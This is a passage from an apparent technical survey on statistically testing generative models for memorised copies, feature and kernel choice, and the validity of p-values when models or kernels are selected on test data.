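The rejections under shuffling may be correct. A model can fit its training images slightly too closely without reproducing any of them, and it then does treat them differently from held-out images. Counting only outputs that are nearly identical to a real image is therefore a better way to find copies. Here, an output counted as a near-duplicate only if it lay within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

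Planting copies among a model's outputs shows how many a test needs before it detects copying. Majhi and Bagchi took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy training images. The test that counts near-duplicates rejected the model in every repetition with ten copies, while the test based on the share of outputs nearer to a training image needed about 50. A model that passes may therefore still have copied a few training examples, which may matter a lot if the training data contain medical records.

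A tester who has the model's density could use the same shuffle, with the difference in average log-likelihood between training and held-out data as the statistic. This test would also reject models that overfit without copying, but a very high density at individual training images would suggest that the model can reproduce them, even if no copies appeared in the generated sample.

### Tests on features

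Most tests on images, and many on audio, compare features from a pretrained network instead of the raw data. If P = Q, the features also have the same distribution, so a rejection is valid evidence that the model is wrong. But Bischoff and colleagues point out that such networks generally map different inputs to the same features, so a model can match the feature distribution exactly and still get the images wrong. For instance, if a network trained to recognise animals ignores faint scan lines, a test on its features will pass a generator that adds such lines to every picture.

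Comparing features instead of raw pixels can miss some errors, but testers accept this because it makes other errors easier to detect. A wrong shape, for example, may change the pixel distances between images very little. Kansal and colleagues suggest that physicists use quantities they already measure, such as the properties of particle jets, which are easier to interpret than a network's features.

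The choice of features also affects tests for copying. Majhi and Bagchi examined 1,826 images that the image generator Stable Diffusion had produced from prompts known to trigger memorised images. Only 39 were pixel-level copies. Most of the others resembled the training image in layout, and a network designed to detect copies can recognise that resemblance.

Even with the same features, the result can depend on the kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two music generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with real recordings. Using one network's features, they found Stable Audio closer to the real music in 19 of 20 comparisons with the default audio kernel, but MusicGen closer in all 20 with a narrower one.

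Model-based tests usually can't use features from a feature network. To get the probability of a feature vector, the tester would have to add up the model's probabilities for every image that produces it. The tester could compare the features of real and simulated data instead, but that would be a two-sample test. Tests that use the density of the raw data can detect errors that a feature network discards, including errors that no user would notice.

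### Choosing a model or kernel on the test data

A p-value is valid only if the tester would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all wrong, and a test that rejects each of them 90% of the time. If the results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one version passes. Testing all versions against the same real data makes the results correlated, which lowers that chance. Even so, a developer who reports only the version that passed has far more than a 10% chance of passing a wrong model.

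Choosing the kernel after seeing the results usually causes the opposite error, rejecting a correct model. With ten kernels, the chance of this error can rise from 5% to 40%.

The remedy is to divide the real data into three parts: one for training, one for choosing the model and the kernel, and one for a single test. This leaves fewer real points for the test, which reduces its power. In the earlier example of a mean that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, with 1,000 real and 10,000 generated points, power falls from 85% to 59% when half of the real data is set aside. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) compared tests on CIFAR-10 generators with 1,000 images in each sample. For one generator, MeanFlow, MMD tests that used all the data for testing had more power than tests that split it.

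Some choices don't require a split. Majhi and Bagchi note that a shuffling test stays exact if the tester makes a choice using the pooled data without the labels, such as setting the kernel width to the median distance between all points. Choices that use the labels don't have this guarantee, even when they look like harmless preprocessing. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each sample's own mean before shuffling, to see what differences remained. This makes the difference between the means zero for the actual labels but not for the shuffled ones, so they don't treat the resulting rejection rates as measures of power.

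Instead of splitting the data, the tester can choose the kernel again for every shuffle or, in a model-based Monte Carlo test, for every simulated dataset. Doing the same for the model would require the developer to repeat the whole process of training and selection each time, so both kinds of test need real data that played no part in choosing the model.

The split must also be random. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used the first half of a music collection sorted by genre as their reference, and the test rejected the second half with every kernel in all 20 runs, although both halves were real music.
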